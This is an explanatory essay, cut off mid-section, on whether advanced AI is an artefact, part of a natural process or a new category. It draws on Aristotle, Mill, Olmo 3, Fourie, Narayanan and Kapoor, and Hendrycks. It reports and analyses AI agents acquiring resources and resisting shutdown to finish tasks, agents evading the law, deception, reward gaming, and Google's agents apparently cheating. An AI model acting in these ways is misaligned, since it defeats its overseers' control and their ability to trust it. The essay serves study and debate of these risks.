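# Whether advanced AI is natural, artefactual or a separate category

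## What natural and artefactual mean, and why AI is hard to place

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what sort of thing it is. Some treat an AI system as a tool that a company built. Others see it as the latest product of a natural process that also produced animals and human culture, and still others as a new kind of thing that fits neither description. The disagreement draws on an old philosophical distinction between natural things and artefacts, which are things that someone makes on purpose, usually to serve a function. It also matters in practice because people may guard against different dangers in a tool, an organism and something without precedent.

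Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developers published the data, the code and the intermediate versions, so outsiders can see how they made it. It is a family of language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply, released by the Allen Institute for AI in late 2025. It is small beside the leading commercial models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine the program's output for a given input. The version that reasons in writing before it answers took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation. The work used a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips and cost $2.75 million by the team's estimate.

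People who call Olmo 3 an artefact can point to the institute that built it, the budget and the long published record of decisions. People who see it as the product of a natural process can answer that nobody wrote its 32 billion parameters, that its training text accumulated through human culture, and that it descends from earlier models. People who put it in a separate category can argue that no earlier tool could hold a conversation or work towards a goal over many steps, and that, unlike an organism, it can be copied exactly in a few minutes.

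Definitions from within the field do not settle whether AI is natural or artefactual. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines AI as "non-biological intelligence", which does not require a maker. It defines an AI model as a computer program "often automatically created by learning from data", which does not specify how much of the creation is done by people.

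### Aristotle's bed

The distinction goes back to Aristotle's *Physics*, written in the fourth century BC. He argues that animals, plants and the simple bodies (earth, fire, air and water) exist by nature because each has within itself a source of motion and rest. "Motion" here includes growth, shrinkage and alteration as well as change of place. A bed or a coat has such a source only through the natural material it is made of. A bed, for example, rots because it is wood.

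Aristotle cites an earlier thinker, Antiphon, who argued that if someone planted a wooden bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not another bed. Antiphon concluded that a thing's real nature is its material, and that the arrangement a carpenter gives it is incidental. Aristotle preferred to locate a thing's nature in its form, because human beings produce other human beings, whereas beds don't reproduce.

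On this account, one object can be natural under one description and artificial under another. The chips that run Olmo 3 conduct electricity and heat up because of what silicon and metal are, but they run a language model because people arranged them to. Classifying the model therefore depends on what it does as a model. After training, its parameters change only if someone changes them, so in this respect it is like the bed. During training, they change at every step in response to the model's own errors. This looks more like alteration from within, although people wrote the procedure and started it.

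Aristotle also considers a doctor who cures himself. The man causes his own recovery, but he does so as a doctor, and it is an accident that the doctor and the patient are the same person. Aristotle allows that some artificial products may likewise cause changes in themselves, though not because of the kind of thing they are. An AI system that writes code for its own next version might be an example. The comparison is weaker if developers built the system to do this, because then it is no accident that the system changes itself.

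Philosophers have often denied artefacts the standing of rocks, animals and persons. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) gives two reasons for this: an artefact can have several purposes, intended or not, and many different physical objects can serve any one purpose. Both are unusually true of language models. The same parameters can be used to help with a legal letter or a computer program, and they can run on many different machines.

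### The modern definition and its hard cases

Most philosophers now start from the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Artifact*, where an artefact is an object that someone intentionally makes for a purpose. This sets three conditions. The maker must intend to produce the object, which excludes the shavings that fall from a woodcarver's knife. The maker must modify some material, which excludes a stick picked up and thrown for a dog. And the object must have a purpose, which excludes scraps from idly tearing up paper.

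Each condition is a matter of degree. People who walk daily from the kitchen to the vegetable garden wear a path without meaning to, and it may look the same as one made on purpose. A plain stone used as a hammer gradually becomes rounder, and no particular blow turns it into a modified object. Scale makes cities harder to classify, because people plan the houses, the drains and some of the streets, but in most cities nobody planned the whole.

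Domesticated plants and animals are even harder to classify. Breeders choose which dogs to mate for their skill at herding, but nobody designs each of the puppies' bones. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, holds that seedless grapes still have a biological function, although their lack of seeds makes them seem purely artefactual. The fruit helps the vine spread by attracting people who eat it and propagate the plant without seeds, so the grape performs its cultural function by performing its biological one, and vice versa.

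Sperber concluded that "artefact" is not useful as a theoretical term. Others kept the term and added classes between natural and artefactual, such as Risto Hilpinen's "residue" for sawdust and similar by-products. The encyclopedia takes a middle position, that people may draw lines across a continuum if they can explain why they need them. It is fair to ask the same of anyone who wants to classify AI.

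In *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, Juvshik (2021) argues for a stricter test, on which something is an artefact of a given kind only if it is the successful product of an intention to make that kind of thing. An intention somewhere in the causal history is not enough. A person who plants an acorn helps to cause an oak tree, but the planter's intention is not part of what makes the tree an oak, so the oak is not an artefact. Juvshik does count objects made automatically by a machine or program as artefacts. He argues that an intention is involved in those cases too, though not where one would normally expect it.

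Olmo 3 passes this test as a language model, since its developers set out to make one and succeeded, but its individual traits may not. Juvshik notes that some products have to match their maker's plan more closely than others. A baker can stray far from the recipe and still make a cake, whereas a radio has to match its maker's concept closely. The Olmo team guided development largely by scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding, knowledge and chat, and many different models could reach the same scores. A habit that nobody asked for and nobody noticed until later would resemble the sawdust from making a table more than it resembles a table leg, although sawdust falls away and the habit stays in the model.

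### Two senses of "nature"

The dispute is partly about what "nature" means. In his 1874 essay *On Nature*, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill distinguished two senses of the word. In the broad sense, it means all existing powers and everything that happens through them. In this sense, "everything which is artificial is natural", since a ship floats by the same laws as an uprooted tree. People only move things into positions where existing forces act on them, and Mill counted even the intelligence that plans the work among the powers of nature. In the narrow sense, "nature" covers only what happens without human agency, or without voluntary and intentional human agency.

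"AI is natural" is trivially true in the broad sense, because computer chips obey physics, as do the engineers who design them. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker defends a modern version of this position, arguing that beings with intentions are part of nature, so the whole process of making artefacts takes place within it. But the claim is equally true of beds, bridges and bacteria, so it doesn't identify anything distinctive about AI. In the narrow sense, it is false by definition, since people set out to make AI systems. Anyone who wants to defend it has to mean something more specific, for example that AI systems change over time in the way that living populations do.

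Mill's narrow sense is ambiguous, however, because "without human agency" and "without intentional human agency" are different conditions. An unplanned trait of a trained model meets only the second, since human activity produced the trait but nobody intended it. So a model can be artificial as a whole and still have features that count as natural under the second condition.

Mill's larger complaint was that people use "natural" to praise and "unnatural" to condemn. Neither definition supports this. Someone who swallows poison follows the laws of nature as much as someone who eats dinner. By the same reasoning, AI could be natural without being safe or inevitable.

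### How training works

Training automatically adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs score well on a chosen measure, called the objective. Developers first choose the objective, the data and the architecture, which is the layout of the network of simple units that the data pass through. A language model is first trained mainly to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The parameters begin as more or less random numbers. The program predicts a token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, calculates how a small change in each parameter would reduce the error, and makes those changes. This stage covered about 5.5 trillion tokens for the larger Olmo 3 model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that this optimisation process discovers the features a network comes to use, and that no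 engineer writes them by hand. Later stages adjust the parameters in the same way, but the targets are worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem.

People keep making choices after the procedure starts. Ettinger and colleagues ran their later training stages several times with different settings, and at one point merged two parallel runs and tested the results before choosing which version to keep. Some choices are also automated. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, the developers used about 4.9 million processor-hours to generate synthetic training data. Part of that work was discarding problems that the model already solved too often to learn much from, so the model's performance affected which problems it was trained on next. People separately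 dispute how much of the result counts as design, and some say that developers grow models rather than make them.

### Four questions

Arguments about what AI is tend to mix up the questions of where it came from, how its properties were fixed, whose ends it serves and what drives its further development. Even for familiar things, some of the answers can suggest that the thing is natural while others suggest that it is artefactual.

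| | Where did it come from? | What fixed its properties? | Whose ends does it serve? | What drives its further development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden bed | A carpenter made it | The carpenter's plan and the strength of wood | The sleeper's | People redesign beds |
| Sheepdog | A mating that a breeder arranged | Inheritance, growth and schooling | The shepherd's and the dog's own | Breeding, with some natural selection |
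| Unplanned footpath | People walking | Where they happened to tread | The walkers' | More walking, or weeds |

Olmo 3 is clearly artefactual in origin, because an institute set out to make a language model and made one. Its raw material came largely from people who had written web pages and academic papers for other purposes, but makers need not produce their own materials, just as a carpenter does not make the wood. Its properties are a mixed case, because the developers chose what to reward while the training procedure determined the values of the model's parameters.

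Ends are more complicated because several parties have them. The developers tuned one version of Olmo 3 for brevity because they judged that typical users want short, clear replies. A business that builds the model into a product adds its own aims. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies Aristotle's scheme to AI and concludes that AI systems are artefacts because people impose their ends from outside, through design, training and deployment. (Instrumental goals are those a system pursues because they help with many other goals.) He adds that people can impose different ends on the hardware, the model and the service, and that these ends may conflict.

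Conflicts of this sort matter most for agents. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, and Bengio and colleagues' definition adds that it does so "with little to no human oversight". Users often state the goal in ordinary language, and the system works out the steps. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, so it is an attempt to control the answer to the question about ends. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable agent with the wrong goals would pose an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers classify such risks as natural or anthropogenic (human-caused), mainly by origin.

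Olmo 3 looks least like a bed when we ask what drives its further development. The team planned some of that development, running its reinforcement learning for longer and releasing the improved model as Olmo 3.1. But the institute also published everything others need to alter the model at any stage, and it does not decide what they will do with it. Developers elsewhere can also train a new "student" model on the outputs of an existing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this technique, known as distillation, as a cheap way to pass on capabilities, even those of models whose parameters are secret. Meanwhile, companies and countries compete to produce stronger systems. Each new model may have a maker with a plan, but, as with most cities, no one plans the sequence as a whole. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about Olmo 3 and still disagree about how to classify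 it, because one is thinking of the institute that built it and the other of the competition that will shape its successors.

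## The view that AI is an artefact

People who regard AI as an artefact focus on the institute that built Olmo 3 rather than the competition among developers. Companies likewise own commercial models, sell access to them and can alter or withdraw them. People set the purposes of these systems, first through training and then through instructions, and when a system does harm, some person or organisation can answer for it. On this view, saying that an AI system wants something is speaking loosely, like saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warm.

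People can hold this view and still think AI is powerful and dangerous, since cars are artefacts too and they kill people. But those who hold it disagree about how much trouble an artefact can cause when carrying out a long and complicated task.

### Machines without goals of their own

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues from biology that algorithms cannot have goals of their own. He starts with how a cell stays alive. The cell makes its own proteins, fats and nucleic acids, which take up their working shapes only in the regulated fluid inside the cell. The cell also makes the membranes and transport proteins that regulate this fluid. Each process depends on the others, so the cell continually rebuilds itself. This is called autopoiesis, or self-manufacture. It gives an organism a first goal, to go on existing, which nobody assigned to it. A bacterium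 that swims towards food serves that goal without thought or intention.

According to Jaeger, nothing in an algorithm corresponds to this. People supply its instructions, its data, its objective and the computer it runs on. Even a large language model has a task that people gave it, continuing a text. Jaeger accepts that some programs select between tasks without human intervention, but says they still do so on behalf of a person or organisation, so they are tools that agents use rather than agents themselves.

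Jaeger adds two further differences. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one computer can run many programs, whereas in a cell the genetic code and the machinery that reads it produce each other. Organisms also have to cope with badly defined problems, while an algorithm deals only with data that someone has already put into a suitable form. Jaeger argues that larger models would not remove these differences, because agency depends on how a system is organised, whatever its size. He concedes that programmers have long been able to simulate self-producing systems, but argues that a simulation would leave out part of what an organism can do. If anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory.

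Part of this conclusion follows from Jaeger's definition of general intelligence, which requires the ability to set one's own goals. So a system that never does this cannot be generally intelligent, however many tasks it performs better than people. Jaeger grants that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks, and he advises that public debate concentrate on the dangers and opportunities of current, narrow AI. That advice also depends on the premise that a system without goals of its own will not escape its makers' control, which the biology does not establish.

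### What imposed ends require

Fourie agrees with Jaeger that people impose an AI system's ends from outside, but he does not therefore expect the system to be docile. He first asks how anything can behave regularly towards an end that is not its own. Aristotle thought that fire rises by its own nature. A man who goes to market for vegetables and meets a debtor who repays him gains by chance. A bed supports a sleeper neither by nature nor by chance, since wood has no tendency towards sleep and yet the support is no accident.

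Aristotle's explanation is hypothetical necessity. Something is hypothetically necessary if a certain end requires it, rather than being necessary whatever anyone wants. A house, for example, requires bricks and beams in a certain arrangement. A carpenter can choose to make something to sleep on, but can't choose whether it then has to be stable, roughly level and a suitable size.

Fourie argues that the requirements for an AI system depend on its end, how long it has to pursue that end, and its environment. In his example, if developers train a system by rewarding it for planning far ahead, and someone then deploys it where resources are limited, acquiring resources can become necessary even though no designer made it a goal.

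Suppose a business tells an agent to keep an online shop running for a year and gives it a fixed amount of computing time. The number of customers grows, and the allotment will now last only nine months. Every plan that keeps the shop open for the whole year requires getting more computing time. If nobody else can run the shop, every such plan also requires the agent to stay switched on. The agent would not need more computing time if the assignment lasted only a month or the allotment were unlimited.

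Jaeger may be right that an algorithm has no inborn drive to survive, but an agent with a long assignment can behave as if it had one. Fourie concludes that such instrumental goals are not bugs. Removing a bug makes a program work better, but if the business blocks the agent from getting more computing time and changes nothing else, the shop closes after nine months. Fourie therefore recommends managing them as standing features of the artefact. Developers and regulators would shape the system's ends, constraints and environment so that whatever it has to do to succeed is acceptable.

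Other unwanted behaviour arises when the training data, a user's request and a quirk of the computer network combine in a way nobody foresaw, just as the shopper and the debtor happened to meet. Fourie thinks developers cannot eliminate this behaviour either, because they cannot anticipate every combination. He also argues that an organism's nature limits what it can turn into, so a horse cannot become a cow. An artefact has no such inner limit and can defeat its maker's purpose while working exactly as built.

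For the near term, he proposes shortening the period over which a system effectively plans. An agent that looks after the shop one day at a time, with a person assigning each day's work, has no use today for the computing time the shop will need in the tenth month. The drawback is that such an agent is less useful to businesses, which want agents partly for long jobs.

"Necessary" is a strong word for many of these cases, because extra resources often only make success more likely, whereas a house cannot be built without materials. The agent could also tell the business that the allotment is too small, and if the developers count that as doing the job well, it no longer has to obtain more by itself. Fourie writes only that resource acquisition "can become" necessary, and he describes the empirical evidence on instrumental goals as limited. Experiments are needed to determine how often real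 systems behave like this. His argument does show that calling something a tool does not guarantee that it will do only what its makers intended.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known recent version of the artefact view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They still consider "normal" AI a major technology, in the same class as electricity and the internet.

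"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes AI methods from applications and adoption. A new method can appear suddenly, but it changes little until someone turns it into a product and organisations learn to use it. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings and working practices around it. Where mistakes can cause serious harm, organisations have more reason to adopt AI slowly. The software company Epic produced a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

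Radiology fits the pattern. In Prospect in 2025, Ethan Zuckerman recalled that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had told people in 2016 to stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has hired 55 per cent more radiologists.

The other half of the essay is about power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing, but greater capability leads to a loss of control only if it first gives AI systems more power. They say that people who fear superintelligence doubt anyone can prevent this, and so concentrate on making powerful systems benign. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from gaining that power, using methods from ordinary engineering. They would give a system only the access its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and stop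 it automatically when it crosses a set limit. These measures resemble the management Fourie recommends.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks it discusses, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. The paper compares this to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurement settled which.

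In a famous thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no organisation would give such a system the opportunity. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

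This works for faults that show early, but a system that behaved well until it had power would pass the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They regard deception as an engineering problem on which developers have an advantage, because they can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems as detectors.

Narayanan and Kapoor also identify the design that worries Fourie, training a system to maximise a single objective over a long period, as notorious for going wrong. One boat-racing program circled endlessly to hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. They expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. That is plausible for an agent as inept as the boat-racing program, but the agent in Fourie's argument causes trouble because it is competent.

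### Large models as cultural technology

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, the political scientist Henry Farrell and colleagues argued in 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies, which let people draw on information that other people have accumulated. They grouped the models with writing, print, and institutions such as markets and bureaucracies, and argued that it is a mistake to regard them mainly as intelligent agents.

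The essay *AI as Social Technology* gives a technical basis for this. Language models are very good statistical models of human language, including computer code, and people can set them up to produce text that loosely approximates human reasoning. The essay treats this as a new force in the world, and calls stories about paperclip makers and self-aware markets "not nearly weird enough". Farrell's lecture *Understanding AI as a social technology* discusses the debate between Narayanan and Kapoor, on one side, and Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, whose *AI 2027* scenario describes very rapid progress, on the other.

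The comparison with a library suits a model that answers questions better than an agent. A library holds what people have written, but it does not expand itself when it runs out of room. Once someone connects a language model to other software and gives it a long task, Fourie's argument applies to it, wherever its knowledge came from.

### Which risks come first, and who answers for them

If AI is an artefact, the first place to look for danger is among the people who make and use it. Misuse is the clearest case. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that training models to refuse will do much to prevent misuse. They would strengthen email filters, browsers and staff training, which protect people whether a person or an AI wrote the message. They hold developers and deployers primarily responsible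 for accidents and defects such as the sepsis tool's, and support regulation where the market gives companies too little reason to be careful.

If AI is normal technology, they rank risks such as inequality, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and the concentration of power above catastrophic ones. These risks arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests, so a perfectly obedient system could make them worse. Concentration also makes accidents worse, because a fault in an agent that controlled almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale.

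Makers may also escape responsibility. If an algorithm always acts on somebody's behalf, as Jaeger holds, then nobody can reasonably blame the machine, but it may be hard to establish who is responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Language models involve more parties, and the developer, the business that builds a product on the model and the user can each blame the others. Product liability law is one attempt to assign responsibility.

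Assigning it also requires knowing whether the system that did the harm is the one that somebody tested and approved. Developers retrain AI systems, which changes their parameters. If "the same system" meant "the same physical make-up", each retraining would produce a new one. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes a criterion based on function. Two AI systems of a given kind are the same system if and only if they meet three conditions:

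- They perform the same technical function, such as predicting individual credit risk.
- They adhere to the same criteria of trustworthiness, meaning the capabilities that a system must maintain to work correctly in its setting.
- They keep compatible levels of trustworthiness.

The criterion also applies to a single system at two times. A hospital's diagnostic tool could remain the same system after retraining if it stayed accurate and fair enough, but if its performance collapsed, the hospital would in effect have a different system under the old name. Regulators therefore have a reason to check a system again after it changes.

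The criterion depends heavily on what "compatible" means. Ferrario requires identity to be transitive, so if A is the same system as B, and B the same as C, then A is the same as C. If "compatible" meant "nearly equal", ten small declines could add up to a large one. Each version would be compatible with the one before, so the first and last would count as the same system by transitivity but as different systems when compared directly. To avoid this, someone has to fix the acceptable levels in advance. The criterion is also harder to apply to a general model such as Olmo 3, which has no single function, than to a credit-scoring product.

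### The dispute over self-improvement

The most direct challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor came later in 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*. The project expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, with each generation of AI systems developing a better one. It expects the resulting models to be so capable that any calculation about what AI cannot do would be irrelevant. This objection is compatible with the fact that people make AI. Its target is the inference from earlier technologies, such as the dynamo, which did not design better versions of themselves.

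Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They said the important bottlenecks lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Experiments on people take time, and organisations and laws change slowly. They also thought AI researchers were nowhere near achieving recursive self-improvement. But in a footnote they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

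The footnote is a significant concession, because self-improvement would make no difference to the thesis if the outside limits held however capable AI became. Some limits probably would hold, such as the years it takes to see whether a drug has long-term side effects. Others, such as a manager's caution or a network's security, might not hold against a sufficiently persuasive or skilful system. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many of the limits are of the second kind. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Good evidence to the contrary would count against their view.

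Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about forecasting political events. Alexander objected that humans evolved on the African savannah, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability has always included tools as well as biology, and that AI is one of those tools, so AI should be compared with people who use AI. That is fair as long as the people contribute something, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in chess a person working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it.

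Other critics have focused on the word "normal". Zuckerman is sympathetic to the argument but worries about the word, and Narayanan and Kapoor have since said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, although that would not make the essay false.

Kapoor and Narayanan have also reported evidence that agents are becoming more independent. In May 2026, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from one prompt for about $900. The group found the claim hard to check, partly because Google had not published the "single prompt", which ran to thousands of lines. But they accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence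 that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

In an earlier run, the agents appeared to cheat, so Google's team added safeguards and reran the task. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, in which developers catch a fault and redesign the system. It also fits Fourie's view, because the agents pursued a goal that people had given them in a way that nobody had asked for.

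The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the economy slowly, but thinks its risks make it abnormal because they emerge without even the developers knowing. Kapoor and Narayanan responded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They point out that their case about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and never depended on slow adoption, since an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change. Programs that find security flaws on a scale no person could match have been freely available for years, and defenders, who know their own systems better, made them a standard protection. Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that such transitions are painless, and warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

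Slow adoption would not necessarily hold back an AI agent acting outside its instructions either. The original essay relies on the same defences here, arguing that whatever protects critical systems from criminals will also help protect them from misaligned AI. The strength of the normal-technology view on the worst risks therefore depends largely on whether anyone builds those defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American government's record on this as underwhelming.

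## The view that AI is part of a natural process

The artefact view starts with whoever made a particular system. Other writers start with the whole succession of systems, which nobody plans, and compare it with the history of life. They claim that technology as a whole develops like a natural system. They also claim that natural selection acts on AI systems, so that some variants spread at the expense of others because of traits they pass on. A person can accept either claim and reject the other, and the two need different evidence.

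### Technology as a natural system

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, uses the word "technium" for the whole interconnected system of technology, in which he includes laws, institutions and works of art as well as machines. In his book *What Technology Wants* (2010), he argues that the technium has tendencies of its own, for example towards greater complexity and diversity. Part of his evidence is that people have often made the same invention independently at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so the world would probably have had telephones without Bell. Kelly thinks the telephone was inevitable, but that there was room for choice over details such as the particular handsets and telephone companies.

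The geologist Peter Haff uses "technosphere" for the worldwide network of transport, power, communication, finance and government, together with the people who work in it. He calls it a geological phenomenon, comparable to the atmosphere or biosphere, because it moves matter and uses energy on a planetary scale and no person or group controls it. Most people can do little to alter its large systems. But the technosphere depends on people's work, so it can last only if it keeps most of them alive and able to function. If AI did the work instead, people would lose some of that protection.

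In her essay *AI Is Life*, the physicist and astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker argues that some objects are too complex to arise by chance and appear only where evolution has built up information over a very long time. A language model, for instance, could not exist without computers and written text, which could not exist without people and their ancestors. Walker therefore regards technology as part of life rather than a substitute for it.

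These accounts make it seem a little arbitrary to name the company that trained a model as its only source. But Walker's argument applies equally to a wooden bed, since carpenters have an evolutionary history too. The argument comes close to Mill's broad sense of "nature", in which everything artificial is natural. Haff's account is more specific, because researchers could investigate how far people can alter large technical systems, but it doesn't predict how any AI system will behave. Predicting behaviour requires a mechanism, and natural selection is the obvious candidate.

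### Three conditions and a worked example

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin stated the conditions for natural selection in terms general enough to cover things that are not alive. Two philosophers, Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set them out before asking how well they fit AI. In brief, they are:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in ways that affect how well they reproduce.
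- Differential copying: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in how widely variants spread. There are many models, and users adapt them to different jobs. A new model inherits from older ones when developers adjust an existing model, reuse its training data or imitate its behaviour. Some models spread further than others because they are cheaper or more accurate. Successive versions must resemble each other but need not be exact copies.

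The trait must also help cause the difference in copying. If a chatbot spreads only because its owner installs it on every phone it sells, selection has not acted on how the chatbot answers questions.

Suppose, as an invented example, that businesses use two variants of an office assistant. The number of copies of variant A grows by 30 per cent a month, and the number of copies of variant B by 10 per cent. A starts with 1 per cent of the population, so the ratio of A to B is 1 to 99. Each month the ratio rises by a factor of 1.30/1.10, or about 1.18. A reaches half the population when the ratio reaches 1, after *n* months, where

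(1.30/1.10)ⁿ = 99, so *n* = ln 99 / ln(1.30/1.10) ≈ 27.5.

A takes about 28 months to draw level with B. It has only 7 per cent of the population after one year and 36 per cent after two. By the time A draws level, the number of copies of B has grown almost fourteenfold, so B's developer may have seen only success. If A grew by 12 per cent a month instead of 30, closer to B's rate, it would need about 21 years to reach half the population.

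The calculation is the same whether A spreads because it does better work, costs less, flatters its users or is hard to uninstall. Lewontin's conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones.

### Hendrycks on competition

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition will spread AI traits that are bad for people. In his scenario, companies that hand more work to AI agents undercut those that don't, so the others follow. Managers who have seen no errors for months check less and give the agents broader goals and access to bank accounts. Most companies tell their agents not to break the law, but a few tell them not to get caught breaking it. An agent with the weaker rule has more options, so it does better whenever an undetected offence would be profitable.

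He makes a similar argument about shutdown. A firm is more likely to deactivate an agent that is simple to remove than one so entangled in its daily operations that removing it would be disruptive. Agents that are hard to remove can therefore accumulate even if nobody wants them. An agent can also spread by seeming useful when its users cannot tell whether it is.

Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish, meaning that it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others. The agent doesn't have to intend this. Male lions that kill a rival's cubs, for example, leave more descendants than those that don't, even though they aren't trying to.

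Selection has also produced a great deal of cooperation. Animals tend to help others that can return the favour or that share their genes. Hendrycks argues that neither reason would lead AI systems to cooperate with people, because people would have little to offer systems far more capable than themselves and have too little in common with them to count as kin. The same mechanisms might lead AI systems to cooperate with one another and leave people out.

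Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly, however. He says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, and by that standard so was the power loom. Boudry and Friederich accept that even domesticated animals can be said to carry "selfish" replicators, but point out that this does not make the animals themselves selfish or domineering. Hendrycks's more alarming conclusion requires agents that deceive people and seek power, and whether these spread depends on how often customers, courts and rival companies catch them.

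In an appendix, Hendrycks contrasts his account with one in which the danger comes from a failure in training. The main differences are these:

| | Training-failure account | Hendrycks's evolutionary account |
|---|---|---|
| What an advanced agent resembles | An optimiser | A living thing |
| Which systems matter | One system in a top laboratory | Many systems acting in the world |
| Role of intention | The AI intends to disempower people | Selfish behaviour can arise with or without intent |
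| How the harm happens | A fanatical optimiser destroys humanity | Evolutionary forces wear humanity down |
| Effect of imperfect alignment | Any misalignment is fatal | Some misalignment is inevitable |
| Remedy | One airtight technical solution | Many social and technical measures |

The training-failure column is Hendrycks's summary of views he disagrees with, and few people would accept every line of it. But the two views do lead to different expectations. He argues that an agent obsessed with making paperclips would do badly in a world full of competitors, because agents without the obsession would use their resources better. His account therefore implies that fanatical goals are less likely and ordinary ruthlessness is more likely.

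### Whether AI would have animal drives

Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, objects to the comparison with living things. An animal has one body, one point of view and one course of action at a time. If it dies before reproducing, its line ends. Generations of selection under these conditions produced creatures that struggle to survive. AI systems have no such history, and people can organise them in ways that have no parallel in animals. Drexler accepts that someone could build an AI system that behaved like an animal, but he criticises researchers for treating this possibility as inevitable.

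Language models illustrate his point. When an operator stops one running copy, the stored parameters remain intact and other copies keep running. Nothing about this arrangement makes stopping harmful to a copy. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, also criticises the assumption that advanced AI will behave much as organisms do. It argues that natural selection shaped the everyday goals of animals with brains to serve reproduction, whereas AI has an engineered history.

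Drexler's objection is convincing against anyone who expects AI to fear death simply because animals do. It is less convincing against Hendrycks, who predicts how selection will shape AI from now on. Language models also learn from text written by humans, who do have a history of struggle, so the models may pick up some of the resulting habits.

An experiment shows how selection can work on agents that have no past struggle for survival and are unaware of a present one. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had groups of 20 agents answer arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the model's standing instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, while in the other mistakes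 were free but each token of output cost 1 unit.

When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters' program replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a rewrite of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have been planning how to win.

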